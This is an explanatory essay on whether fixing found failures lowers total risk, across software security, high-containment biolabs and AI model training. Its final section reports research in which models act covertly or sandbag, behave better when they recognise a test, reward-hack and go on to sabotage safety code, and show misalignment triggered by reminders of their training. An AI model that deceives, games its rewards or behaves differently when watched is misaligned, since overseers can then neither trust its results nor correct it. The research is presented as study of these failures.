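After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 1% chance of failing in the next 10. The airliner standard is on the scale of a billion hours. Before the program had an even chance of lasting that long, testers would have to run it for a billion hours without a failure, which is about 114,000 years. Running a thousand copies day and night would still take about 114 years.

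Testers could start with a favourable opinion, but they would need evidence for it. Suppose a company's methods have produced ten programs and all ten have met the standard. On similar assumptions, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will meet it, which leaves about an 8% chance that it won't.

A system can also compare the answers of several programs written by separate teams to do the same job. In experiments, this improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so the teams make mistakes in the same places, which is another form of common-cause failure.

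Butler and Finelli (1993) similarly found, in *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software*, that reliability growth models do not remove the need for excessive testing. Reliability growth is therefore good evidence that a program is improving, but not that it is safe enough for an aircraft or a reactor.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini judged that their basic message still held. Cheaper computers had made it possible to simulate far more hours of use, so the main doubt had shifted to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the software that checked the answers was correct. They also explained that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence available, rejecting the common reading that they had set a fixed number. For example, a few lines of code that shut down a reactor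 are easier to assess than an air traffic control network.

### Faults that attackers look for

An attacker who knows about a software fault can trigger it on purpose, even if it is nearly harmless in ordinary use because it strikes only once in 5,000 years. How often a security hole causes failures therefore depends mainly on who has found it and how many computers still have it, so past failures are a poor guide to which holes most need repair.

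Software companies and independent researchers work hard to find security holes before attackers do. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2004) questioned whether this helps. A hole that only a well-meaning researcher knows about does no harm unless an attacker finds it independently or someone discloses it. The benefit of finding and patching a hole therefore depends on how likely attackers were to find it themselves.

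The likelihood that attackers would have found a patched hole themselves depends on how many holes the program has. Suppose it has 1,000, attackers find 10 of them a year at random, and researchers find and patch 50 others. Attackers would have found about 1% of those 50 in the next year, so the patches prevent an average of 0.5 discoveries. If the program has only 100 holes, the same patches prevent five. The benefit grows the longer people keep using the program. Over ten years, at the same yearly chance of discovery, the patches would prevent about 5 discoveries in the first case and 33 in the second. But publishing the patches draws attackers' attention to all 50 holes.

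If researchers were depleting a limited number of security holes, they should find fewer as a program ages. Rescorla looked for this decline and could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. This lack of evidence for improvement does not show that software fails to improve.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found better evidence in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied 7.5 years of changes to OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security. To separate old security holes from new ones, they identified the code that was already there when the period began. This old code contained 62% of the reported holes, and the rate of reports about it fell significantly. The improvement was slow, since it took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old holes. Ozment acknowledges in a note to his earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery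 and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, that the decline began later and was more gradual than he had first estimated.

OpenBSD is a favourable case, and a fall in reports could be partly because researchers ran out of ways to find holes, even though holes remained. The result also concerns old code, while the other 38% of the holes came from code that developers added during the study. The whole system becomes safer only if developers patch holes faster than new ones appear.

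Security holes can also survive for many years. The blog post *Good enough reliability models* plots the survival of 2,860 of them in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The number remaining falls steeply for about 1,000 days and then slowly for more than 16 years. Adams's records suggest that this happens because the holes that are easy to find are fixed first.

### Fast patches and the CrowdStrike failure

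A patch protects the computers that receive it but can endanger the rest. Attackers can compare the program before and after the patch to locate the faulty code, then exploit it on computers that still lack the patch. Total risk falls if most users install the patch quickly, and may rise if many do not. As with the trades that Whipple described, some of the risk moves to other people, here the owners who update slowly or whose equipment is too old to take the patch.

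Automatic updates shorten this race, but they also let one mistake reach millions of computers at once. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. Falcon runs deep inside the operating system to watch for attacks, so an error in it can crash the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, the update required the program to read 21 values when it had only 20. Earlier tests had never used the 21st value, so they missed the mismatch.

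Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of those running Windows. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not start properly, and staff had to repair them by hand.

The update was meant to help Falcon recognise new methods of attack, so the failure was an offsetting risk. It was also a huge common-cause failure, because the computers belonged to unconnected organisations that had bought the same protection. The incident does not show that Falcon did more harm than good. That would depend on how many attacks it had stopped, and no public figure is reliable enough to settle the question.

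CrowdStrike has since begun to release such updates in stages. If 1% of the affected computers had received the faulty update first and the company had noticed the crashes before continuing, about 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million. But releasing in stages delays protection for everyone else. A delay of an hour or two adds little risk when attackers need days to exploit a hole, but more if they can do it within hours.

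### The surge of 2026

AI has greatly increased the number of security flaws that people find. Software developers and researchers recorded more than 100,000 between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026).

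Most of these holes probably existed before anyone recorded them, so the longer list does not by itself mean that software became more dangerous.

VulnCheck found that the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, but the total number of vulnerabilities has grown. At that rate, attackers would exploit roughly 1,400 of 100,000 vulnerabilities, compared with fewer than 700 of the 2025 total. If the share has really held steady, the number exploited has more than doubled. Better monitoring may account for part of the increase, and attackers may exploit some of the latest vulnerabilities only later.

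Repairs are lagging behind discovery. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI models have found in other people's software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), VulnCheck's review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%. Some of the reports may be recent, and some fixes may be missing from the ledger.

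Hurrying through the backlog has its own risk. If maintainers repaired all 4,866 flaws and got 14.8% of the fixes wrong, the lowest rate Yin and colleagues found, they would make about 720 incorrect repairs. AI tools may now lower this rate, but programmers also have many more reports to handle. Because attackers exploit so few flaws, maintainers can reduce more risk by first repairing those that attackers are using, or are likely to use, than by working through the list in order.

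In October 2026 two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on an estimated 70% of websites, nearly caused a widespread emergency. Researchers had found the flaws with OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers issued urgent fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). News of the flaws had leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) describes fears that attackers with AI would move faster than the repairs. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites.

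Five days after the patches, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). Quick patching and the temporary restrictions may have prevented it. Mass exploitation could also have gone undetected, because intruders can stay hidden for months.

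AI changes both sides of Rescorla's argument. When attackers can search code with little effort, they are more likely to find any given security hole themselves, so leaving it alone is less safe than it was in 2004. But AI can also help them learn about a hole from its patch more quickly, which makes disclosure more dangerous for anyone slow to install the patch. The case for finding holes has therefore become stronger where owners can patch within hours or days, and weaker for equipment they seldom or never update.

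None of the 2026 counts measures total risk. A hole in PHP could do more damage than thousands of holes in obscure programs, and the amount of software in use keeps growing. Researchers would need records of how often attackers break in and how much harm they do, including break-ins that victims conceal or never notice, to tell whether patching has lowered the total. The OpenBSD study shows that finding and fixing holes can make old code safer. It is still unclear whether software users as a whole are safer than they were before the surge.

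## High-containment laboratories: safer rooms and more of them

Since 2001 the United States has tightened the safety and security rules for laboratories that study dangerous microbes, and it has also built many more of them. As with software, this growth makes it hard to tell whether the laboratories have become safer overall, although the government can try to count them.

### What containment does

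American guidelines sort laboratories into four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and level 2 is for moderate hazards. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when people breathe them in, and level 4 is for the most dangerous ones, which often have no vaccine or treatment. Laboratories at levels 3 and 4 are called "high-containment".

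Biosafety levels address two known risks: a worker may catch the disease, or the microbe may escape through the air, in waste or with a person leaving the building. Following the principle of defence in depth, each level adds protections to those below it, such as enclosed work cabinets, restricted entry, filtered air and, in many level 4 laboratories, sealed suits.

Laboratory work seems to have become safer. In 1976 the microbiologist Robert Pike catalogued 3,921 laboratory infections from several decades, about 4% of them fatal. Blacksell and colleagues (2024) reviewed published reports from 2000 to 2021 and found 309 infections and eight deaths. Pike also gathered unpublished cases by survey, so the totals are not directly comparable.

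### The anthrax letters and the expansion

In autumn 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Annual federal spending on civilian biodefence then rose from under $1 billion to several billion dollars, and some of the money paid for new laboratories.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tried to measure the expansion. Its *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007) counts five level 4 laboratories before the attacks and 15 afterwards, including at least one still being planned. Its *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) covers level 3 laboratories registered to hold "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government controls most strictly. The number of these laboratories rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008, but no agency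 knew how many other level 3 laboratories existed.

A federal commission reported in 2008 that nearly 15,000 people had clearance to handle select agents. No comparable figure exists from before 2001, because the earlier rules covered only facilities that shipped or received these agents.

The auditors found that no agency was responsible for assessing the total risk from these laboratories. GAO recommended that a single body regularly assess how many laboratories the country needed, how many it had and what aggregate risk they posed. In 2014 GAO still described oversight as fragmented and self-policing, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. That summer, mistakes at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had potentially exposed staff to anthrax and bird flu.

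### A suspect inside the defence programme

The FBI concluded that the letters came from Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's biodefence institute in Maryland. Ivins died in 2008, before prosecutors brought charges. When the Justice Department closed the case in 2010, it said that Ivins had planned and carried out the attacks alone.

A committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the laboratory evidence and found that it could not by itself establish where the anthrax came from (*Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). The committee's chair called the evidence consistent with the FBI's conclusion "but not as definitive as stated" (Associated Press, 2011). The FBI and the Justice Department replied that their case rested on the whole investigation. The review weakened the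 scientific part of the case but did not point to another suspect.

If the FBI was right, the attack that prompted the expansion came from within the defensive programme. The government responded by giving many more people access to dangerous pathogens, but it also required everyone with access to pass an FBI background check. One suspected insider is too little evidence to estimate how often cleared people carry out attacks, so nobody can calculate whether the better checks reduced the risk more than the larger workforce increased it. Sagan's warning about insiders among nuclear guards applies here too.

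### More laboratories, each of them safer

Because total risk grows in proportion to exposure, halving the risk per laboratory while tripling the number of laboratories makes the total 0.5 × 3, or 1.5 times what it was. The table starts from 100 laboratories that each carry one unit of risk:

| | Laboratories | Risk per laboratory | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Risk halved, number tripled | 300 | 0.5 | 150 |
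| Risk cut by two-thirds, number tripled | 300 | 0.33 | 100 |
| Risk halved, growth as in registered level 3 laboratories, 2004–2008 | 328 | 0.5 | 164 |

For total risk to stay level during those four years, the risk per registered laboratory would have had to fall by about 70%, and nobody measured whether it did. Experts told GAO that new laboratories with inexperienced staff might be more dangerous than established ones, which would make such a large fall less likely.

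The number of laboratories is a crude measure of exposure, however, because a room that stands empty most of the week adds little risk. The pathogens studied matter even more, because the losses are heavy-tailed. A pathogen that does not pass between people can harm a few workers, but one that spreads easily can harm millions. Adding one laboratory that studies easily spread pathogens could therefore raise total risk more than adding hundreds that study only pathogens that do not pass between people.

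### Pirbright

In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle, pigs and sheep but very rarely people, broke out on farms near Pirbright in southern England. The virus matched a strain used at a site a few miles away, where a government-funded research institute and a vaccine manufacturer, Merial, worked on the disease.

British investigators concluded that the virus had probably escaped through old, leaking drains that carried waste from both organisations. Heavy rain may have brought it to the surface, and construction vehicles may then have carried contaminated soil off the site. The investigators could not establish which organisation had released the virus. People at the site had known for years that the drains needed work but had not agreed on who should pay for it.

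The outbreak reached eight farms or other premises and cost the government and the livestock industry about £150 million. The British outbreak of 2001, which did not come from a laboratory, led to the slaughter of more than six million animals and cost about £8 billion. The Pirbright institute helps countries around the world identify the disease. If this work cut the cost of one outbreak like that of 2001 by 2%, the saving would cover the cost of the 2007 escape.

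### The influenza of 1977

H1N1 influenza stopped circulating among people in 1957, when a new strain replaced it. In May 1977 it reappeared in northeast China, and it soon spread to the Soviet Union and then the rest of the world. Most people who fell ill were under about 21, because older people had some immunity from before 1957. The illness was usually mild. Estimates of the number of deaths vary widely, and a commonly quoted one is 700,000.

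The virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza changes as it spreads, so 27 years of circulation would have made the virus quite different. It had almost certainly spent those years in storage. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences and Their Likely Origin* gives two likely explanations, a laboratory accident and an escape from a trial of a vaccine made with live, weakened virus.

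Some evidence suggests that a vaccine trial caused the 1977 H1N1 outbreak. In April 1976, after a different H1N1 strain had appeared in New Jersey, experts at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting urged extreme caution in developing live vaccines from it. They had heard that several researchers outside Western Europe planned to do so, according to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*. In 2004 the virologist Peter Palese attributed the 1977 outbreak to vaccine trials on several thousand military recruits, citing a personal communication from the Chinese virologist C. M. Chu. Many samples of the 1977 virus also had a trait typical of weakened vaccine strains.

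But *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* notes that not all the samples had it. The 1976 warning concerned the New Jersey strain, not the one that spread. Nobody has published records of the trial that Chu described. Soviet and Chinese laboratories told the WHO at the time that they had never kept the virus or had not worked with it for years. If that was true, it would also count against an ordinary accident. The evidence for a human origin is strong, but it is only circumstantial for a vaccine trial in particular.

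The difference matters for the thesis because better containment could have stopped a leak from a laboratory, but not a trial in which researchers deliberately gave the virus to people who then went about their lives. If there was such a trial, it was prompted by fear of an epidemic and helped to cause one.

In a milder case in 2005, protective work spread a dangerous virus. Laboratories in 18 countries received samples meant to test whether they could identify viruses correctly. The samples contained an influenza strain that had not circulated since 1968, so nobody born after that year had immunity to it. Health authorities told the laboratories to destroy the samples, and no outbreak followed.

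### What the accident records can show

Since 2004 the CDC has received reports of possible thefts, losses and releases of select agents. Henkel and colleagues (2012), who worked there, counted 727 reports for 2004–2010. They found 11 infections among laboratory workers, none fatal and none known to have spread to anyone else.

The annual number of reports rose from 16 in 2004 to 269 in 2010, about a 17-fold increase, while the number of registered level 3 laboratories increased between three- and fourfold. It is more likely that staff were reporting more of what happened than that each laboratory had become much more dangerous, because laboratories came under closer scrutiny during those years. Elvik and Voll faced the same puzzle with Norway's railways.

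One reason for the scrutiny was a case at Texas A&M University, where a worker was infected with a select agent in February 2006. The university did not report it until April 2007, after a private watchdog group had asked for its records. The lessons GAO drew from the case included barriers to reporting and confusion about what counts as an exposure.

Another estimate comes from the level 3 laboratories of one federal institute. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) cite three accidental infections there in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003, or about one for every 100 years of full-time work. With only three cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to nearly 3% a year. If all 15,000 cleared people had worked full time at a rate of 1% a year, about 150 would have caught an infection each year, but the CDC's records contain fewer than two a year. Many infections could have gone unreported,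 but the gap doesn't show how many, because most cleared people spend far less than full time in containment and practice may have improved.

Some infections go unreported because nobody notices the accident. Fewer than a fifth of the cases in Pike's catalogue followed a known accident, so staff can be infected in a laboratory that has no accidents on record.

Reporting rules also leave gaps. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, has required reports only from research involving recombinant or synthetic genetic material. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed covering all biohazards, including unmodified microbes. Institutions would have to report every incident at levels 3 and 4, and confirmed or possible infections at any level, according to a summary by NIH (2026). If the proposal takes effect, recorded accidents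 will probably rise even if laboratories become safer.

Global records are weaker still. Blacksell and colleagues found 16 published cases of microbes escaping from laboratories between 2000 and 2021, but many countries have no public register. Domestic Preparedness' *Integrating Research Labs into Emergency Response* describes how high-containment laboratories are also spreading to countries with widely varying oversight. The Global BioLabs project counted 51 level 4 laboratories in operation in 2023 and 18 more under construction or planned.

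### The outbreaks that laboratories prevent

These laboratories affect total risk not only through escapes but also through vaccines, diagnostic tests and surveillance, which affect natural outbreaks. For example, scientists at Canada's level 4 laboratory in Winnipeg helped to create an Ebola vaccine. In a 2015 trial of the vaccine in Guinea, nobody in the groups assigned to immediate vaccination developed the disease ten or more days later, compared with 16 people in the groups assigned to delayed vaccination.

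The benefits of high-containment laboratories could be far larger than their recorded harm. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from Covid-19 in their first year of use. Researchers tested several of those vaccines on infected animals in high-containment laboratories. If that work accounted for 5% of the lives saved, it prevented about 720,000 deaths, close to the number commonly attributed to the 1977 influenza.

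But scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from an animal or a laboratory. The WHO estimates that the pandemic led to 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Someone who gave a laboratory origin only a 10% probability would have to count about 1.5 million expected deaths from laboratories. The balance for the past 50 years therefore depends mostly on one disputed event.

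Even if the benefits of high-containment laboratories outweighed their risks overall, that would not justify every new one. The first few level 4 laboratories in a country let researchers there study diseases they could not study before. The fifteenth may mostly repeat work done elsewhere, but its risk does not shrink as its benefit does. This is why GAO wanted somebody to assess how many laboratories the country needed.

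### Rules for risky research since May 2025

Gain-of-function research alters a microbe in ways that may make it more harmful or help it spread, often to learn how it might evolve or how to defend against it. A federal policy for overseeing such work was due to start on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to replace it (White House, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, 2025). The order also told them to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, and to end funding for such research in China and other countries of concern.

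Agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report. The replacement was due within 120 days but took more than 14 months. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, works as follows:

1. Researchers who want federal money must state in writing whether their project could produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily or recreating an extinct one.
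2. If it could, and if serious harm to society could follow, the researcher and the institution must assess the risks and benefits and plan how to keep the work from crossing the line.
3. A single independent board reviews the project and advises the funding agency. It may also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose researchers answered no.
4. Agencies may not fund a project that aims at one of the outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing it, if serious harm could follow. Violators can lose federal research funding for up to five years.

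NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps paused projects on hold until agencies publish detailed guidance and the board exists. It gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance to institutions.

The ban could create an offsetting risk by stopping work that would have helped in a natural outbreak. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that could detect, prevent and treat illness (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Huxiu reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favoured stricter rules, thinks the wording is so uncertain that the policy could be too lax or too strict. The policy does exempt the development of essential medical products,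 and the board can review urgent work within 30 days.

Each of these judgements covers a single project. Suppose the board approves 50 projects, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious outbreak. Each looks acceptable alone, but together they carry about a 5% chance of causing at least one. The policy sets no limit on that total and does not require anyone to calculate it. Its definition of research includes the construction of level 3 and level 4 laboratories, but it does not take into account how many the country already has.

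The government will collect some of the information needed to estimate total risk. The board must publish its recommendations each year, and institutions that receive federal money must report relevant research funded from other sources. The NIH proposal would add better accident reports. The estimate would also require records of how many hours people work in high containment and with which kinds of microbe.

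## AI models: training away the failures that tests find

Developers of AI models can do something that laboratory regulators cannot, which is to run the same test thousands of times before and after a change. But they can't repair a model the way a programmer repairs software. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical settings that training has adjusted, and no line of code tells the model to lie. Developers therefore patch behaviour indirectly:

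1. Testers put the model in situations where it might misbehave and count how often it does.
2. Developers train the model further, by giving it examples of better behaviour or by rewarding better answers.
3. Testers run the tests again. If the bad behaviour is still too common, the developers return to step 2.

Total risk depends on how often a model fails in use, which can differ from how often it fails in tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of all tasks, and further training cuts this to 1% in the tests. If the tests resemble only 60% of real use, and the training changes nothing in the other 40%, the rate in use falls to 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10%, or 4.6%. The developer would report a 90% reduction, but the failure rate in use would have fallen by only 54%.

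Training away one failure may also make another more common, or the developer may give the repaired model more users, more tools or less supervision. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies Leveson's argument about aircraft parts to AI, arguing that a model's good safety scores do not show that the whole system around it is safe.

### Training against covert behaviour

In September 2025, Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They wanted to make models less likely to scheme, meaning to pursue a goal while hiding it from people. They measured covert actions as a stand-in for scheming. In a covert action, a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task, for example by doing badly on a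 test on purpose.

The researchers wrote a short set of principles against covert action and deception. They then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to recall these principles and reason about them before acting. To test whether the effects of training carried over to other tasks, they used 26 evaluations, with more than 180 test environments, that differed from the training tasks.

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold in both models, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. In a harder test, the researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and then applied the same remedy. The remedy only partly stopped the model from pursuing the goal, and testers who searched further still found misbehaviour.

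The remaining 0.4% could matter for a widely used model, since it would mean 4,000 covert actions in every million tasks. But the tests used situations designed to elicit covert actions, so the rate in ordinary use may be much lower.

### Models that recognise a test

Models like o3 write out their reasoning before they answer. After the training, this reasoning more often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results can improve far more than its behaviour in use.

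Schoen and colleagues tried to separate this effect from real improvement by editing the reasoning. They removed or inserted passages in which the model recognised a test, then let the model continue. Models acted covertly less often when they thought they were being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that such reasoning changes the rate of covert actions. Schoen and colleagues could not rule out that test awareness explained part of the improvement.

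Better recognition of tests is unlikely to be the only reason o3 acted covertly less often after the training. If it were, o3 would have had to recognise about 97% of the tests in which it would otherwise have acted covertly. If it recognised half of them, the training must still have cut covert actions in the other half to about a sixteenth.

Nobody knows how many tests o3 recognised, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models whose internal activity researchers can inspect. In every model, a simple measure of that activity distinguished test prompts from real conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of test recognition, and the internal measure barely predicted which answers contained one. The measure may partly have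 detected differences in subject matter, since the real conversations came from ordinary chats and the test prompts from standard benchmarks.

A comparison of two Anthropic models supports the same conclusion. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the models after each interaction whether it had been a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports a detection rate of 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 45.5% for its successor, Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A tester who counted only these unprompted remarks would have concluded that test awareness had fallen.

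Test awareness doesn't always improve behaviour. Earlier experiments found that its effect differed between models in size and direction, so testers cannot apply a standard correction. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. In its research agenda, AISI cites a finding that penalising a model for the bad reasoning it writes down can make its misbehaviour harder to see without removing it.

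### Misbehaviour that spreads from cheating

The OpenAI and Apollo researchers targeted a known failure. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025) is about failures that training produced.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Sometimes the model earns the reward without doing the task, for example by making a faulty program pass its checks. This is called reward hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about several such tricks and trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training where those tricks would work.

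The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' goals and cooperated with malicious users. When asked to work on the code for a safety research project, it attempted sabotage about 12% of the time. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

Anthropic then tried to repair the model with ordinary safety training on prompts resembling chat conversations. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, report that this reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests. But up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task over many steps, so a developer who tested only chat would have missed it.

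Three other remedies worked better. One was to close the loopholes so that the model never learned to cheat, and another was to include a wider variety of situations in the safety training. The third, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but its broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%, probably because a model with permission to cheat does not learn to behave like a generally dishonest assistant.

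Inoculation therefore reduces a severe failure while leaving a milder one in place. Closing the loopholes removes both failures if developers find every loophole. The report on *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes how the developers had an AI agent search their training tasks for loopholes, closed those it found and ran it again until it could find no more. As with software, there may still be loopholes that this one searcher could not find.

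### Replications in 2026

Two groups repeated Anthropic's experiment on models that anyone can download, with different results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four such models at AISI for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. All four learned to cheat when their instructions described the tricks, but broader misalignment was inconsistent. Among the models that had learned about the tricks only from training documents, the highest average misalignment score was 12.8%. Most of that came from one test, in which the model framed a colleague for wrongdoing 65% of the time.

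Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect checks, so an honest solution would fail. The model became broadly misaligned as it learned to cheat, and inoculation prompting prevented the misalignment. Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from inoculation, so its success may depend on the model or the training method.

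Jose and Stastny also tried to protect a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix loopholes. The model seemed to accept this view. It defended the view when challenged and applied it to related questions, so by these tests the training had worked.

The researchers then trained the model on the faulty coding problems. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. The patch made the later failure worse, possibly because the documents strengthened the link between cheating and bad behaviour that they were meant to break.

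Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that models could learn reward hacking when only 1% of their training examples contained it. The behavior then resurfaced during reinforcement learning.

### Failures that return in familiar surroundings

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether three common remedies remove emergent misalignment or only confine it to certain situations. They trained OpenAI models on harmful examples, such as recipes with poisonous ingredients or computer code with security holes. They then diluted these with harmless examples, added harmless training afterwards, or changed the instructions to make the bad behaviour seem acceptable. Finally, they asked the models ordinary questions, first in a standard form and then with details that recalled the harmful training:

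| Model and training | Misaligned answers to standard questions | Misaligned answers with reminders of the training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | Up to 8.7% on a single question |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless examples | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

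Even harmless reminders of the training data could trigger misaligned answers. The model trained on fish recipes gave such answers to someone bored on a fishing trip, but not to someone bored on a road trip.

How much this adds to total risk depends on how often such reminders occur in real use. If a tenth of conversations contained one, the GPT-4o model in the second row would give misaligned answers about 2.6% of the time, at least six times the rate on standard questions. In the fourth row, both rates are so low that the difference hardly matters unless the failures are severe.

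Dubiński and colleagues still think the remedies may be worth using, because they often reduced misalignment even when a reminder was present. But one remedy, inoculation, made a failure more common in some circumstances. Without inoculation, a model trained on facts about Hitler's life identified itself as Hitler in 31% of answers to prompts in a particular format. Inoculation cut that rate almost to zero when the model had no other instructions, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers restored the instruction they had used for inoculation.

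These were small experiments that mostly taught models to imitate examples. Anthropic's model instead learned from its own attempts and wrote out its reasoning, and both features seem to help. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, misalignment with the inoculation instruction present was 11.6%, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's answers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a separate reinforcement learning experiment in which adding unfamiliar instructions to every prompt made all the models more misaligned, but only slightly so for those that had received inoculation prompting. Anthropic's 75% to 90% reduction may therefore hold up better than the table suggests, although nobody has tested this on Anthropic's model.

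### Protections that share weaknesses

Developers don't rely on a single patch. They combine several kinds of training and checking, which helps much less if the same condition defeats all of them, as a flood can disable every generator in a basement. Dung and Mai, in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined seven alignment techniques and seven conditions in which they might fail. Five of the techniques are:

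- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kinds they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, following written rules.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find and alter the internal activity linked to traits such as honesty.

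The table gives Dung and Mai's judgements for these five:

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept a large cost for safety | Holds | Holds | Holds | Unclear | Holds |
| Capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds | May fail |
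| AI systems collude | Holds | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Narrow training causes broad misalignment | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Checking work is about as hard as doing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

The first three techniques are the easiest to add to current training methods, but five of the seven conditions could make all three fail. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, the last in the table, so together they might add more protection than two similar techniques that are each more reliable. Nobody has yet shown that debate works for training a leading model.

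Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. "May fail" means only that the chance of failure is not negligible, so two techniques with the same weakness won't necessarily fail together. The last row has the best experimental support, because good behaviour in chat did not carry over to agentic tasks in Anthropic's study.

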